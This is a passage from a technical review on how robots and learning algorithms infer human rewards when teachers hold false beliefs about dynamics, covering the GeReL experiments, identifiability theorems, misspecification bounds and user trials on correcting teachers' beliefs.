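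They first tested the method, called GeReL, in a grid with one good corner and one bad one, using a simulated rater who thought the robot's up and down commands were reversed. GeReL's estimate of the rewards was 12.17 away from the truth, compared with 26.72 for a version that assumed the rater's beliefs were true. That version got the rewards backwards. A rater who wants the robot to go to the top and thinks the down command takes it there will give that command high marks. A learner that assumes the rater knows the controls will then infer that the rater likes the bottom.

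GeReL identified which places the rater liked and disliked, although a distance of 12.17 is not small. A version of an older method that also estimates beliefs came in between, at 16.43. The results were similar when the rater had all four commands mixed up.

The simulated rater judged the robot as GeReL assumes, so the experiment tests the calculation, not whether people rate robots this way. A real person would see the robot go down, whatever they thought the command did. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that, in the standard noisy-rational model, beliefs about the dynamics play no part when someone compares two finished recordings. If people rate results while Gong and Zhang's formula assumes they rate decisions, GeReL could infer false beliefs from ratings that don't depend on beliefs about the dynamics. The formula is more plausible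 when a recording shows the decision but not the risk behind it, as when a robot avoids a room where it might have got stuck.

### The Coffee Robot study

Gong and Zhang then recruited people online to rate a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can use an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and the robots behaved identically in all seven recordings. The researchers kept answers from 12 of the 20 people in each group, excluding those who answered in under three minutes or didn't give the lowest rating to a robot that acted at random.

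Before seeing the recordings, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely the robot was to spill coffee while using an umbrella. The average was 2.92 for the wheeled robot and 3.58 for the humanoid. Gong and Zhang call this a false belief because they had decided that the humanoid would spill less often. But neither robot was real, and participants had no information about this decision. A real humanoid walking with a cup and an umbrella might well spill more than a robot on wheels. The study therefore shows that a robot's appearance can change what people expect, but not that the participants were wrong.

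A robot's appearance also seemed to affect what people wanted. They cared more about the humanoid getting wet (an average of 3.67) than about the wheeled robot getting wet (2.83). A learner given only the ratings would have to separate this difference in wishes from the difference in beliefs.

GeReL inferred from the ratings that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about the robot getting wet, which agreed with both survey answers. The version that assumed people's beliefs were true inferred that the humanoid group cared *less* about the robot getting wet. GeReL's result is encouraging, but only one survey question checked people's wishes, and the inference only had to match the direction of the difference between two small groups, which a guess would do half the time. A stronger test would use the inferred wishes to predict how the same people would rate a robot after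 being told its spill rate.

### What people assume from a robot's looks

Gong and Zhang expected the two robots to produce different beliefs because of earlier work by Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *FFAB*, on what they call the form function attribution bias. People who have never used a robot have little except its form to judge it by. *Warning*, a paper on mismatched expectations, gives the example of someone who assumes a humanoid can hold a conversation, and adds that people also draw on loosely related experience, such as robots in the media. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), people judge a robot's abilities from its appearance quickly and largely automatically, and seeing fictional robots measurably raises what they expect of real ones.

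Most of this research concerns how clever or capable a robot seems, rather than what people believe will follow a particular action. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), people looked at one of three household robots and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for its actions. For all three robots, most explanations attributed mental abilities to the robot, and this was more common for the more human-looking ones. An owner who thinks a robot knows what a cup is may expect it to handle a mug it has never seen.

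People may judge a robot by its size as well as by how human it looks. In *Bot Appétit!* (2025), people in a virtual kitchen imagined working with robots of various shapes, and a robot's size was associated with how competent it seemed. The paper also suggests that people guess what a robot can sense from what its body looks able to do. If so, someone who sees a hand with fingers may assume that it can feel a cup slipping. The robots never moved, so this remains a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

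*Show Me What You Can Do* (2021) deals with people who misjudge how far a robot arm can reach and so give it objects it can't pick up. It models how their beliefs change as they watch the arm move, rather than inferring those beliefs from their choices. Such a model could help a learner guess what a teacher believes from what the teacher has seen, before the teacher gives any feedback.

It is unclear how long first impressions last. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) predicts that people's beliefs will move towards what a robot repeatedly does. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) notes that people can form wrong beliefs about a robot's abilities and keep them even after using it. Both can be true, because a robot's repeated behaviour shows only some of what it can do.

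### Newer methods

The methods described so far date from 2015 to 2020, and much of the later work concerns other kinds of belief. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) estimates what a person believes about the current state of a household by passively monitoring them. Its estimates matched the person's beliefs more closely than those beliefs matched the actual state of the house. But the experiment assumed that the person had perfect perception and recognised objects just as the robot did. The estimates also don't show what the person thinks the robot can do, such as whether it can lift a cup.

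*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to infer people's beliefs from their actions, without examples labelled with the correct belief. Its method often predicted actions at least as well as other methods, and changing the inferred beliefs changed its predictions. This shows that the predictions depend on the inferred beliefs, but not that people hold those beliefs. The same problem arises with the Lunar Lander players, because a model that assumes they think the game is slow could predict their actions well even if their real trouble was slow reactions.

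*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers what a person believes an AI system has *done*. It cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If someone praises the robot after making this mistake, the learner should credit the praise to grasping, because that is what the person thought they saw.

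Lang and Forré describe each belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" and "the hand was near the ball". If people believe both are true in every video, their ratings show only how much they like the two together. Adding a video in which the hand is near the ball but plainly not holding it would let the learner work out how much people like each one. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical and assumes the learner already has a good model of what people believe.

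Other researchers have modelled reaction delays directly. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates a person who sees the cursor after a slight delay and uses an internal model to predict where it is now. A similar model of a Lunar Lander player could include both a delay and a belief about gravity, and researchers could check which one explained the late braking.

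Programs that help people operate robots can also work without estimating the operator's beliefs about dynamics. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) infers which object an operator wants from their gaze and the robot arm's movement, and gradually takes over as its confidence in the inference increases. In tests, it cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% compared with two other methods of sharing control. An operator may look at the right object even when their commands are wrong, so gaze could reveal the goal without showing why the commands were wrong.

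*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct successor to the work of Reddy and colleagues and of Gong and Zhang. Its method jointly estimates a demonstrator's reward and beliefs about the dynamics, with a setting for how accurate the learner expects those beliefs to be. In simulated robot tasks, the method outperformed the leading alternatives. The resulting policy was also robust when the learner assumed from the start that the demonstrator's beliefs were highly accurate.

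That assumption suits an expert better than a beginner, and it can determine what the learner concludes. Suppose the cliff teacher keeps taking the long path, and the learner starts with a 1% probability that a teacher dislikes the edge tile. If it also starts with a 5% probability that a teacher wrongly believes the tile is dangerous, it will end up assigning an 83% probability to the false belief. If it starts with only 0.1% for the false belief, it will end up assigning a 91% probability to the dislike. Both explanations predict the long path almost every time, so seeing the teacher repeat the choice will hardly change either conclusion.

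## Mathematical and simulation results on what false beliefs cost a learner

Theorists have studied how general the ambiguity at the cliff is and how badly it can distort the inferred reward function. Some have proved that a tiny error about the teacher's beliefs can ruin the inference, and others that a small error does only limited harm. Much of the disagreement arises because the proofs make different assumptions about which goals a teacher can have.

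### Same buttons, opposite goals

If a robot in a column of squares has an "up" button and a "down" button, a teacher who wants it at the top but thinks the buttons are swapped will press "down". So will a teacher who wants it at the bottom and knows how the buttons work.

The two teachers' mistakes also look alike. Suppose each press deducts 1 point. Anywhere between the two ends of the column, each teacher thinks the wrong button loses 2 more points than the right one, because it wastes a press and takes another to undo. Under the noisy-rational model, both therefore press "down" about 88% of the time.

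A learner that assumes the teacher understands the real controls will get the first teacher's goal backwards, as happened with Gong and Zhang's simulated rater. Each press of "down" multiplies the odds of "bottom" over "top" by 7.4, so a net five presses multiply them by about 22,000. A learner that also considers that the teacher may have the buttons swapped avoids this overconfidence. However many presses it watches, though, it can't tell whether the teacher wants "bottom" and knows the controls or wants "top" and has them swapped, because both explanations predict every press equally well.

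### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function explain a policy π if

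p(R) = π

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. So if an owner sweeps the floor every evening, a learner could explain the sweeping by assuming that the owner loves dirt and has a planner that always produces sweeping.

More observation can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst loss possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner can't rule out that reward function from the person's behaviour.

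Most of the paper argues that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help the learner rule out contrived ones, such as a sweeper who loves dirt. It measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation also produces the policy, by running the planner on the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

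Several absurd explanations come close to that minimum. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that the person gets 1 point for whatever they do in each state and nothing for anything else. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to state either of these. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. They argue for this step but do not prove it.

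A preference for simple explanations also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. An explanation that reverses the sign of every reward, and uses a planner that treats each reward function as its negative, predicts the same behaviour as the true explanation because the two reversals cancel. Its program is only slightly longer. If it is 2 bits longer, and the learner halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit, then a learner with only these two candidates would give a 20% probability to the person wanting the exact opposite of what they want, however long it watched. Similarly, in the swapped-buttons example, a false belief reverses the actions and a reversed goal restores them.

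People regularly infer what others want and often agree, so these results don't show that the task is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*, and a learning algorithm needs some too.

### Does it help to know how the teacher reasons?

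Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result depends on the teacher's reasoning process being unknown. Their method assumes that the teacher reasons sensibly from goals and beliefs, and infers only those goals and beliefs. This assumption rules out planners that ignore their reward function and planners that seek the worst outcome.

The reply is a weak rebuttal, because a fixed reasoning process is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. That assumption also doesn't distinguish the two teachers in the button example, who reason in the same sensible way and differ only in their goals and beliefs, which Gong and Zhang's method does not fix. Likewise, at the cliff, a believed risk of 1 in 20 and a dislike of 5.4 produce the same choices through the same reasoning. To separate such pairs, the method has to rely on starting assumptions about which goals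 and beliefs are likely, or on data from other situations.

The assumed reasoning process may also be wrong. The teacher who knows that the risk is 1% but weights it as 4% has no false belief, yet a method that explains errors only by false beliefs would have to infer one. Still, Gong and Zhang are right that a designer who can defend some assumptions about how teachers reason has a much smaller problem than the one in the theorem.

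### How small an error is enough?

A learner can have the right model of the teacher's reasoning but be wrong about some quantity in it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors of this kind the standard models tolerate. Its strict test requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. A noisy-rational learner passes if it is wrong only about how erratic the teacher is. A more lenient test requires only that the two reward functions have the same best policies. Under this test, the noisy-rational learner tolerates any teacher who takes the best actions most often, even if the frequencies of the other actions don't fit the learner's formula. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error.

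No standard model passes either test if the learner is wrong about the dynamics the teacher had in mind or about how much the teacher discounts later rewards. However, both tests require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a slight error in the dynamics would give roughly the right ranking, and left the question for later.

Skalse and Abate reached a less encouraging result in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies identically, 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means they rank policies in opposite orders. However close the learner's dynamics are to the teacher's, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

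Their example is a grid whose ground can be firm or slippery. The teacher believes it is slippery, so that the command "right" moves the robot straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The learner knows the ground is firm. Two possible teachers score moves differently, with points chosen here for simplicity. One gains 1 point for any rightward move. The other loses 1 point for a straight move right and gains 2 for a diagonal one. For leftward moves, the signs are reversed for both teachers.

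On the ground they imagine, "right" is worth 1 point to both teachers, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and they give identical demonstrations. On firm ground every move is straight, so "right" gains a point for one teacher and loses a point for the other. The two reward functions are 1 apart, so any reward function the learner infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

With a smaller disagreement about the ground, the rewards have to be larger to produce the same effect. Suppose a step slips 10% of the time and the teacher believes 11%. A teacher who loses 21 points for a safe step and gains 179 for a slip thinks the step is worth

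0.89 × (−21) + 0.11 × 179 = +1

although its true value to that teacher is −1. An error of one percentage point has reversed the sign.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its proof covers every possible reward function, including ones almost nobody has, such as a 179-point preference for the robot slipping. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner that considers a narrower set of reward functions may escape the result. That set must still include what the teacher really wants and exclude the false candidates that would mislead the learner. Some of those are hard to exclude, because few designers would rule out a preference as ordinary as the cliff teacher's supposed dislike of a tile.

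### When a small error does limited harm

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a bad case. They measure the error in the learner's model of the teacher by its *KL divergence*, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability. For any set of recorded demonstrations with continuous actions, and any limit on this divergence, however small, they construct a teacher within the limit whose reward function the learner infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

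The trick is to choose the teacher's errors to fit the recorded action. In a version of their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and so is a person's taste. People like actions close to their taste, so a learner that records the action 0.9 infers a taste near 1. But suppose there is a sliver of actions around 0.9, a trillionth wide, that people with tastes near 0 are a billion times likelier to choose from than the model predicts. They still do so only about once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost right about them. Yet the recorded action fits them far better than it fits anyone else.

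No real teacher is like this, and a smoothness condition excludes such cases. Roughly, as the reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. The technical name is strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. They then prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

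where c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. If the teacher has false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor. Δ is the difference in probability between the teacher's beliefs and the learner's assumption, summed over all the next states, for the action where the two differ most.

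The formula is too loose for safety calculations. Suppose there are four actions, the largest reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the teacher's probabilities for two possible outcomes are each off by one percentage point. Δ is then 0.02, and the limit on the divergence is 16. A teacher who always took an action to which the model assigned a one-in-nine-million chance would produce a divergence of about 16. The result shows that the limit on the harm shrinks with the error, but not that any particular error is small enough to be safe.

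The simulation results are more encouraging. Simulated teachers moved through three grids towards a goal, past lava and a waypoint worth 1 point, and the learner had to infer how much the goal was worth. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but the teachers underestimated this, which can mislead the learner. For example, if the chance of reaching the goal is 50% but the teacher thinks it is 90%, the teacher will skip the waypoint for any goal worth more than 1.11 points. A learner that assumes the teacher knows the true odds will then infer that the goal is worth more than 2 points.

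In these grids, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as teachers' beliefs became more mistaken. Small errors in the model of the teacher's behaviour led to small errors in the reward. The layout also mattered, since the same false belief caused a larger error in one grid than in the others.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model of the pilots that mixed near-perfect play with the imitated human play. Its error fell steadily as the human share rose, which suggests that better models of people help a learner. However, raising the human share always moves the model straight towards the truth, whereas a real improvement might correct one bias and leave another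 that it had been offsetting, which could increase the error.

Skalse and Abate object that real data usually fit many reward functions equally well, so the assumption of a single best one fails. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. If all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its negative are numerically close, even though they reward opposite behaviour.

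Another reason the two sets of results differ is that each simulation by Hong and colleagues left only one number unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Such a learner can misjudge how much the teacher wants the goal, but it can't conclude that the teacher likes lava. The simulations are therefore reassuring about robots whose designers already know nearly everything about what the teacher wants, but much less so about a household robot that has to learn its owner's tastes from scratch.

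### How much worse will the robot do its job?

A designer may care less about the reward function than about the robot's performance. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another, as when an autonomous car learns from someone driving a different car. The learner tries to visit the same states as the expert, equally often. Compared with a learner whose expert shares its dynamics, it loses at most

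γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

where d measures the gap between the two sets of dynamics in the same way as Δ. With a discount of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 in either direction and d = 0.02, the learner loses at most 1.8 points, while the best and worst conceivable totals are 20 points apart. That is a useful guarantee. With a discount of 0.99, the limit is 198 points out of a conceivable 200, which is no guarantee at all. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so a sharper analysis could not improve it across the board.

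This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state the robot is in, which excludes a teacher who cares whether a move was straight or diagonal. They also measure how one policy performs in one environment. A robot that visits the right rooms can do well there with the wrong reward function, and the mistake may show only when the robot moves to another building.

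Their expert has no false beliefs, so the result applies to false beliefs only by analogy. The analogy is closest for teachers who draw a plan, as in the Elfie study, because a drawn route shows where the teacher expects the agent to go, given how the teacher imagines the world. When a teacher steers a real robot, the demonstration records what actually happened, including anything the teacher didn't expect.

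Viano and colleagues also propose a more robust algorithm. During training, an imaginary opponent disturbs some of the robot's transitions, so the robot must learn behaviour that still works when the dynamics differ somewhat. In their experiments, the robust learner's performance was more stable than the standard learner's when the dynamics didn't match.

### Learning the teacher's biases from data

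One possible remedy for a wrong model of the teacher is to learn that model too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated teachers on small grids in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network planner to reproduce what a teacher did.

Their method needs extra assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Both versions assume that a teacher plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version also uses 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the teacher plans, and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The other version has no tasks with known rewards but assumes that the teacher is close to perfect. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the teacher.

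Some of the simulated teachers had false beliefs about the dynamics. Overconfident teachers overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and underconfident teachers underestimated it. The erratic teachers chose according to the noisy-rational formula. The table shows the reward a robot could earn by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Teacher | Assume perfect choices | Assume noisy-rational choices | Learn from known rewards | Learn from a near-perfect start |
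|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, erratic | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, erratic | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 12 teachers | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

For each of the four mistaken teachers, one of the fixed assumptions did about as well as learning. But it was not always the same one, and the wrong choice could be disastrous. The main advantage of learning was that the designer didn't have to know in advance which assumption to make.

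Despite that advantage, the neural network earned less reward with a perfect teacher because it was only an approximate planner. Shah and colleagues got 98% of the maximum reward from an exact planner and about 87% from the network. The exact planner also reached 97.5% with the overconfident teacher, although it made no allowance for overconfidence. The scoring was lenient, since a robot could do well just by finding the best square, and a teacher who takes a foolish route there still reveals where it is. With the erratic overconfident teacher, the exact planner fell to 9%.

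A version without the near-perfect start inferred rewards that were almost worthless, earning 2.6% of the maximum. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted a perfect teacher's next action 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with the near-perfect start. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this, since a learner can predict a teacher's actions well without correctly inferring what the teacher wants.

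### When a mistaken teacher reveals more

A learner that knows its teacher's type of irrationality can infer the reward better than it could from a perfect teacher. Chan, Critch and Dragan found this in 2021, as Hong and colleagues report.

The cliff example shows how this is possible. On firm ground, a teacher with true beliefs takes the short path however large the penalty for a fall, so a learner can't infer the penalty from that choice. A teacher who wrongly believes that the risk of falling is 1 in 20 has to weigh the penalty. If it is F points, the short path seems to be worth 5.6 − 0.05F, and the long path is worth 2. A teacher who reliably picks the option that seems better will take the long path only if F is above 72. A learner that knows about the false belief and sees this teacher take the long path can conclude that the teacher puts the penalty above that threshold, and can use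 this on ground that really is slippery.

### Comparing clips instead of watching actions

Comparisons of recordings contain information that actions alone don't, because the teacher sees what happened. Marklund and Van Roy use this to separate goals from beliefs. In their model, a teacher gives a clip the score

r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + V(s_T)

and tends to choose the clip with the higher score. The r terms are the rewards during the clip, and V(s_T) is how well the teacher expects things to go from the clip's last state. They call this sum the *bootstrapped return*. The learner estimates r and V together and doesn't require V to be accurate, so a false belief about the future can go into V and leave r alone.

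The separation is easiest to see when two clips end in the same state. Suppose both end with a robot vacuum on its charger, but in one the vacuum crossed a rug to get there. The owner's beliefs about what the vacuum will do next apply equally to both clips, so they cancel out. If the owner still prefers one clip, the preference must be about what happened during the clips.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the model on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated teachers, who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other thought the grid wrapped around, which would make the other corners excellent places to be. They often chose different clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At five seconds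 per comparison, that would take a person 21 hours. Learning was slower when the teachers' expectations weighed more heavily in their choices, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

They also prove a theorem that assumes the teacher's goals fit some reward function, and that the teacher prefers one clip to another exactly when he or she would prefer the whole future imagined after it. If r and V fit all such preferences, then r correctly expresses the goals. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the impossibility result. The theorem also requires that nothing in a clip changes the long-run future the teacher imagines. This requirement suits mistakes a robot can recover from, such as a wrong turn, better than permanent ones, such as breaking a vase.

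The approach depends on how people judge clips. If they add up only the rewards they saw, the model still works, because V can be zero everywhere. It fails if they have false beliefs about the dynamics and judge whether each decision was right, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues. A teacher who thinks the grid wraps around would then approve of driving left at the left edge, and the robot would learn to keep driving into the wall. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that none of the three models they compare recovers the goal in this case. This failure is a serious possibility, because Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than adding up rewards did. Only experiments with real teachers can settle how people judge clips, and Marklund and Van Roy used teachers simulated to fit their model.

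### Data that can break the tie

More of the same behaviour won't separate a false belief from an unusual goal, but other data can, such as behaviour on a task whose goal the learner has set. If the learner asks the button-presser to move the robot to the top and the person presses "down", the person evidently believes the buttons are swapped. Reddy and colleagues relied on known goals when they estimated beliefs before rewards. The learner has to assume that the teacher accepts the assigned goal and holds the same belief in the next task. The second assumption may fail, because a person who presses "down" and watches the robot go down may stop believing that the buttons are swapped. That change improves future feedback, but the learner still has to interpret the earlier feedback using the old belief.

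The learner can also ask the teacher a question. "Which way will the robot go if you press this?" would settle the case of the buttons in a few seconds. Even an unreliable answer can help. In the earlier cliff example, the learner started with a 5% probability of a false belief and a 1% probability of a dislike, and ended up 83% sure that the teacher had the false belief. Suppose that, when asked, 80% of teachers with the false belief say the edge is dangerous, and 10% of those without it do. The learner's confidence then rises to 98% if this teacher says the edge is dangerous and falls to 53% if the teacher says it is safe. Asking is less useful when people act on knowledge they can't express, as Smith's students did with the pendulum.

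Finally, the learner can look for situations where the belief makes no difference. If the robot starts at the top of the column and has a new button that everyone knows will keep it still, a teacher who wants the top will press that button and a teacher who wants the bottom will press "down". At the cliff, a designer could add a railing. A teacher who only feared a fall would then take the short path about 98% of the time, and one with a dislike of 5.4 for the tile would take it about 20% of the time, so each short-path choice multiplies the odds of the false belief by about 5. But the designer has to guess correctly what the teacher is wrong about, and a railing wouldn't help if the teacher thinks the robot's wheels will jam on that tile.

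## Trials of ways to correct teachers' beliefs or allow for them

If correcting a belief makes someone teach better, the belief was probably part of the problem. A trial can show this only if it measures both the belief and the teaching, because people may also teach better for other reasons, such as paying closer attention. Most trials so far have measured only one of the two. Some trials try to change what the teacher believes, and others change what the robot asks. At least one changes only how the learner interprets the teacher's answers.

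### A robot that corrects its operator

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat a person's internal dynamics model as something that changes with experience, where Reddy and colleagues had assumed it stays fixed. They describe the person's beliefs by a set of numbers θ, such as how far a robot arm drifts, and write

θ at the next step = f(θ at the start, everything the person has seen and done since)

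Because f is unknown, a neural network is trained to estimate it from recordings of beginners learning to steer, on the assumption that each command was nearly the best one given the person's beliefs at that moment. The robot then uses the estimate to plan its own movements. The arm carries out the average of the person's command and the robot's. The robot scores higher the closer θ comes to the truth and the less the robot changes the person's command.

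In simulations, the robot's teaching corrected simulated people's beliefs faster than practice alone, though the researchers had chosen how these simulated people learned. In the trial with a real arm, 12 people supplied the recordings and 10 others took part, all with technical backgrounds. They pointed a finger at a webcam to steer the arm to four places on a table, while software made the arm drift in one direction. Each person steered both with and without the robot's teaching, and their commands were significantly closer to the best ones with it (p = 0.001).

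The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first. Suppose the arm drifts 2 centimetres per command, and an operator who expects no drift moves 30% of the way from what they expected to what they saw each time. After two commands, they would expect a drift of about 1 centimetre. If the robot made the arm drift 4 centimetres both times, they would expect 2.04 centimetres. They would need 11 commands to get that close from the real drift alone. But an operator who moves 60% of the way each time would end up expecting 3.36 centimetres after the same exaggerated lesson, which is less accurate than what they would expect after seeing only the real drift. The robot therefore needs a good estimate of how each person learns, but Tian and colleagues used one average estimate for everybody.

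It is less clear that the teaching changed anyone's beliefs. The researchers did not measure beliefs directly but used people's commands as a proxy. They recorded those commands while the robot was still altering the arm's movement, not in a later test without help. If people were learning faster, their advantage should have grown from the first half of the session to the second, but the evidence for that was marginal (p = 0.098). People also did not feel that they understood the robot's physics any better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice the difference. The participants may also have gained a skill they couldn't describe, like Smith's students with the pendulum. The researchers did not train a robot on the improved commands.

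### Varied examples and mistakes

Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022), argue that designers should use research on how people learn concepts to choose what to show them. According to one of their two theories, the variation theory of learning, the learner should first see the same thing several times. Then one aspect changes while everything else stays the same, a step called contrast. Next, that aspect stays fixed while the rest changes, and finally everything varies at once.

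The owner of a robot vacuum that can't grip hardwood might watch it cross a carpet a few times, then watch it spin its wheels on hardwood in a room with the same layout. The owner would next watch it on hardwood in other rooms, and then during ordinary housework. Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on teaching robots, and none followed this order. In most of the work on praise and punishment, everything varies from the start, because the robot is learning while the person is still trying to work out what it does.

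Their other theory is that people understand a new thing by comparing it with a familiar one. Pedestrians will expect a delivery robot that looks like a car to move like one, although its wheels may let it slide sideways. Designers can choose a better comparison, but they can't stop people from making comparisons. Serena Booth said in MIT AeroAstro's *How to help humans understand robots* that people will build mental models of robots whether or not anyone helps them. She added that people need to see negative examples, which researchers rarely show them.

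These arguments are theoretical and supported mainly by classroom research. Horter, Glassman and colleagues tested contrast with a robot arm in *Varying How We Teach*. The arm could move naturally or turn its joints one at a time, starting from either the wrist or the shoulder. People had to pick out the wrist-first motion from three videos. The 18 people who had no teaching were right 2.0% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Nearly 90% of their answers were the natural motion, so they shared an expectation that was wrong for this robot.

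Another 19 people watched 14 examples of the wrist-first motion and were then right 52.4% of the time. A third group of 21 watched seven pairs, each showing the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side with the correct one marked. They were right 70.2% of the time. The difference between the two taught groups was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.08), but it was significant for movements with a new start or end point, where the groups scored 50.0% and 72.4% (p = 0.01).

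The comparison somewhat favours contrast, because the test included the motion that the third group had just seen marked as wrong. The calculation for new movements also seems to count each person twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

A later trial, Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), found no reliable benefit from showing learners mistakes. In it, 39 people learned how two simulated robots trade off costs, such as driving through mud or going the long way round. After some demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's route on a new map, and a second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, usually the most common error among earlier learners, and had to explain and correct it.

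The groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards (p = 0.528) and on another a day or so later (p = 0.873), when 30 people returned. The two groups that wrote explanations improved a little between the tests, and the group that didn't got slightly worse. Narayan concludes that explaining and correcting mistakes improves retention, but chance could easily have produced these differences. The trial could also easily have missed a real benefit, because only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test.

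Both trials measured what people expected a robot to do, which is close to measuring their beliefs, but neither then had those people teach a robot.

### Fears that nobody tests

Shaheen and colleagues worry about teachers who never let the robot near an edge they fear. As the cliff example shows, this problem is most serious when the fear is most exaggerated.

One teacher on firm ground might believe that the edge tile causes a fall 1 time in 20, and another 1 time in 3, with each reasoning as if they had seen one fall in that many crossings. The short path becomes the better choice once the believed risk is below 1 in 27. To reach that point, the first teacher would need to see 8 safe crossings and the second would need 25. Under the noisy-rational model, the first teacher takes the short path about one time in five even while believing it is worse, so they should see 8 safe crossings in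 fewer than 40 choices. The second teacher believes the short path is 32 points worse than the long one, so they would take it about once in 80 trillion choices.

Misplaced confidence is easier to correct, though the robot fails in the process, because a teacher who thinks a slippery edge is firm will send the robot across and see it fall.

Someone else therefore has to run the test that the fearful teacher avoids. A manufacturer could show the robot crossing a firm edge safely and, for contrast, falling from an icy one. But people often misread what they watch. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, including some in which the robot followed a script and learned nothing. Its gaze and quick responses still convinced people that it was learning, and they adjusted their demonstrations to suit it. People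 can also miss real learning, since a robot may update after every step but its teacher will notice only when the changes in its behaviour become large enough to see.

### Asking about what is missing

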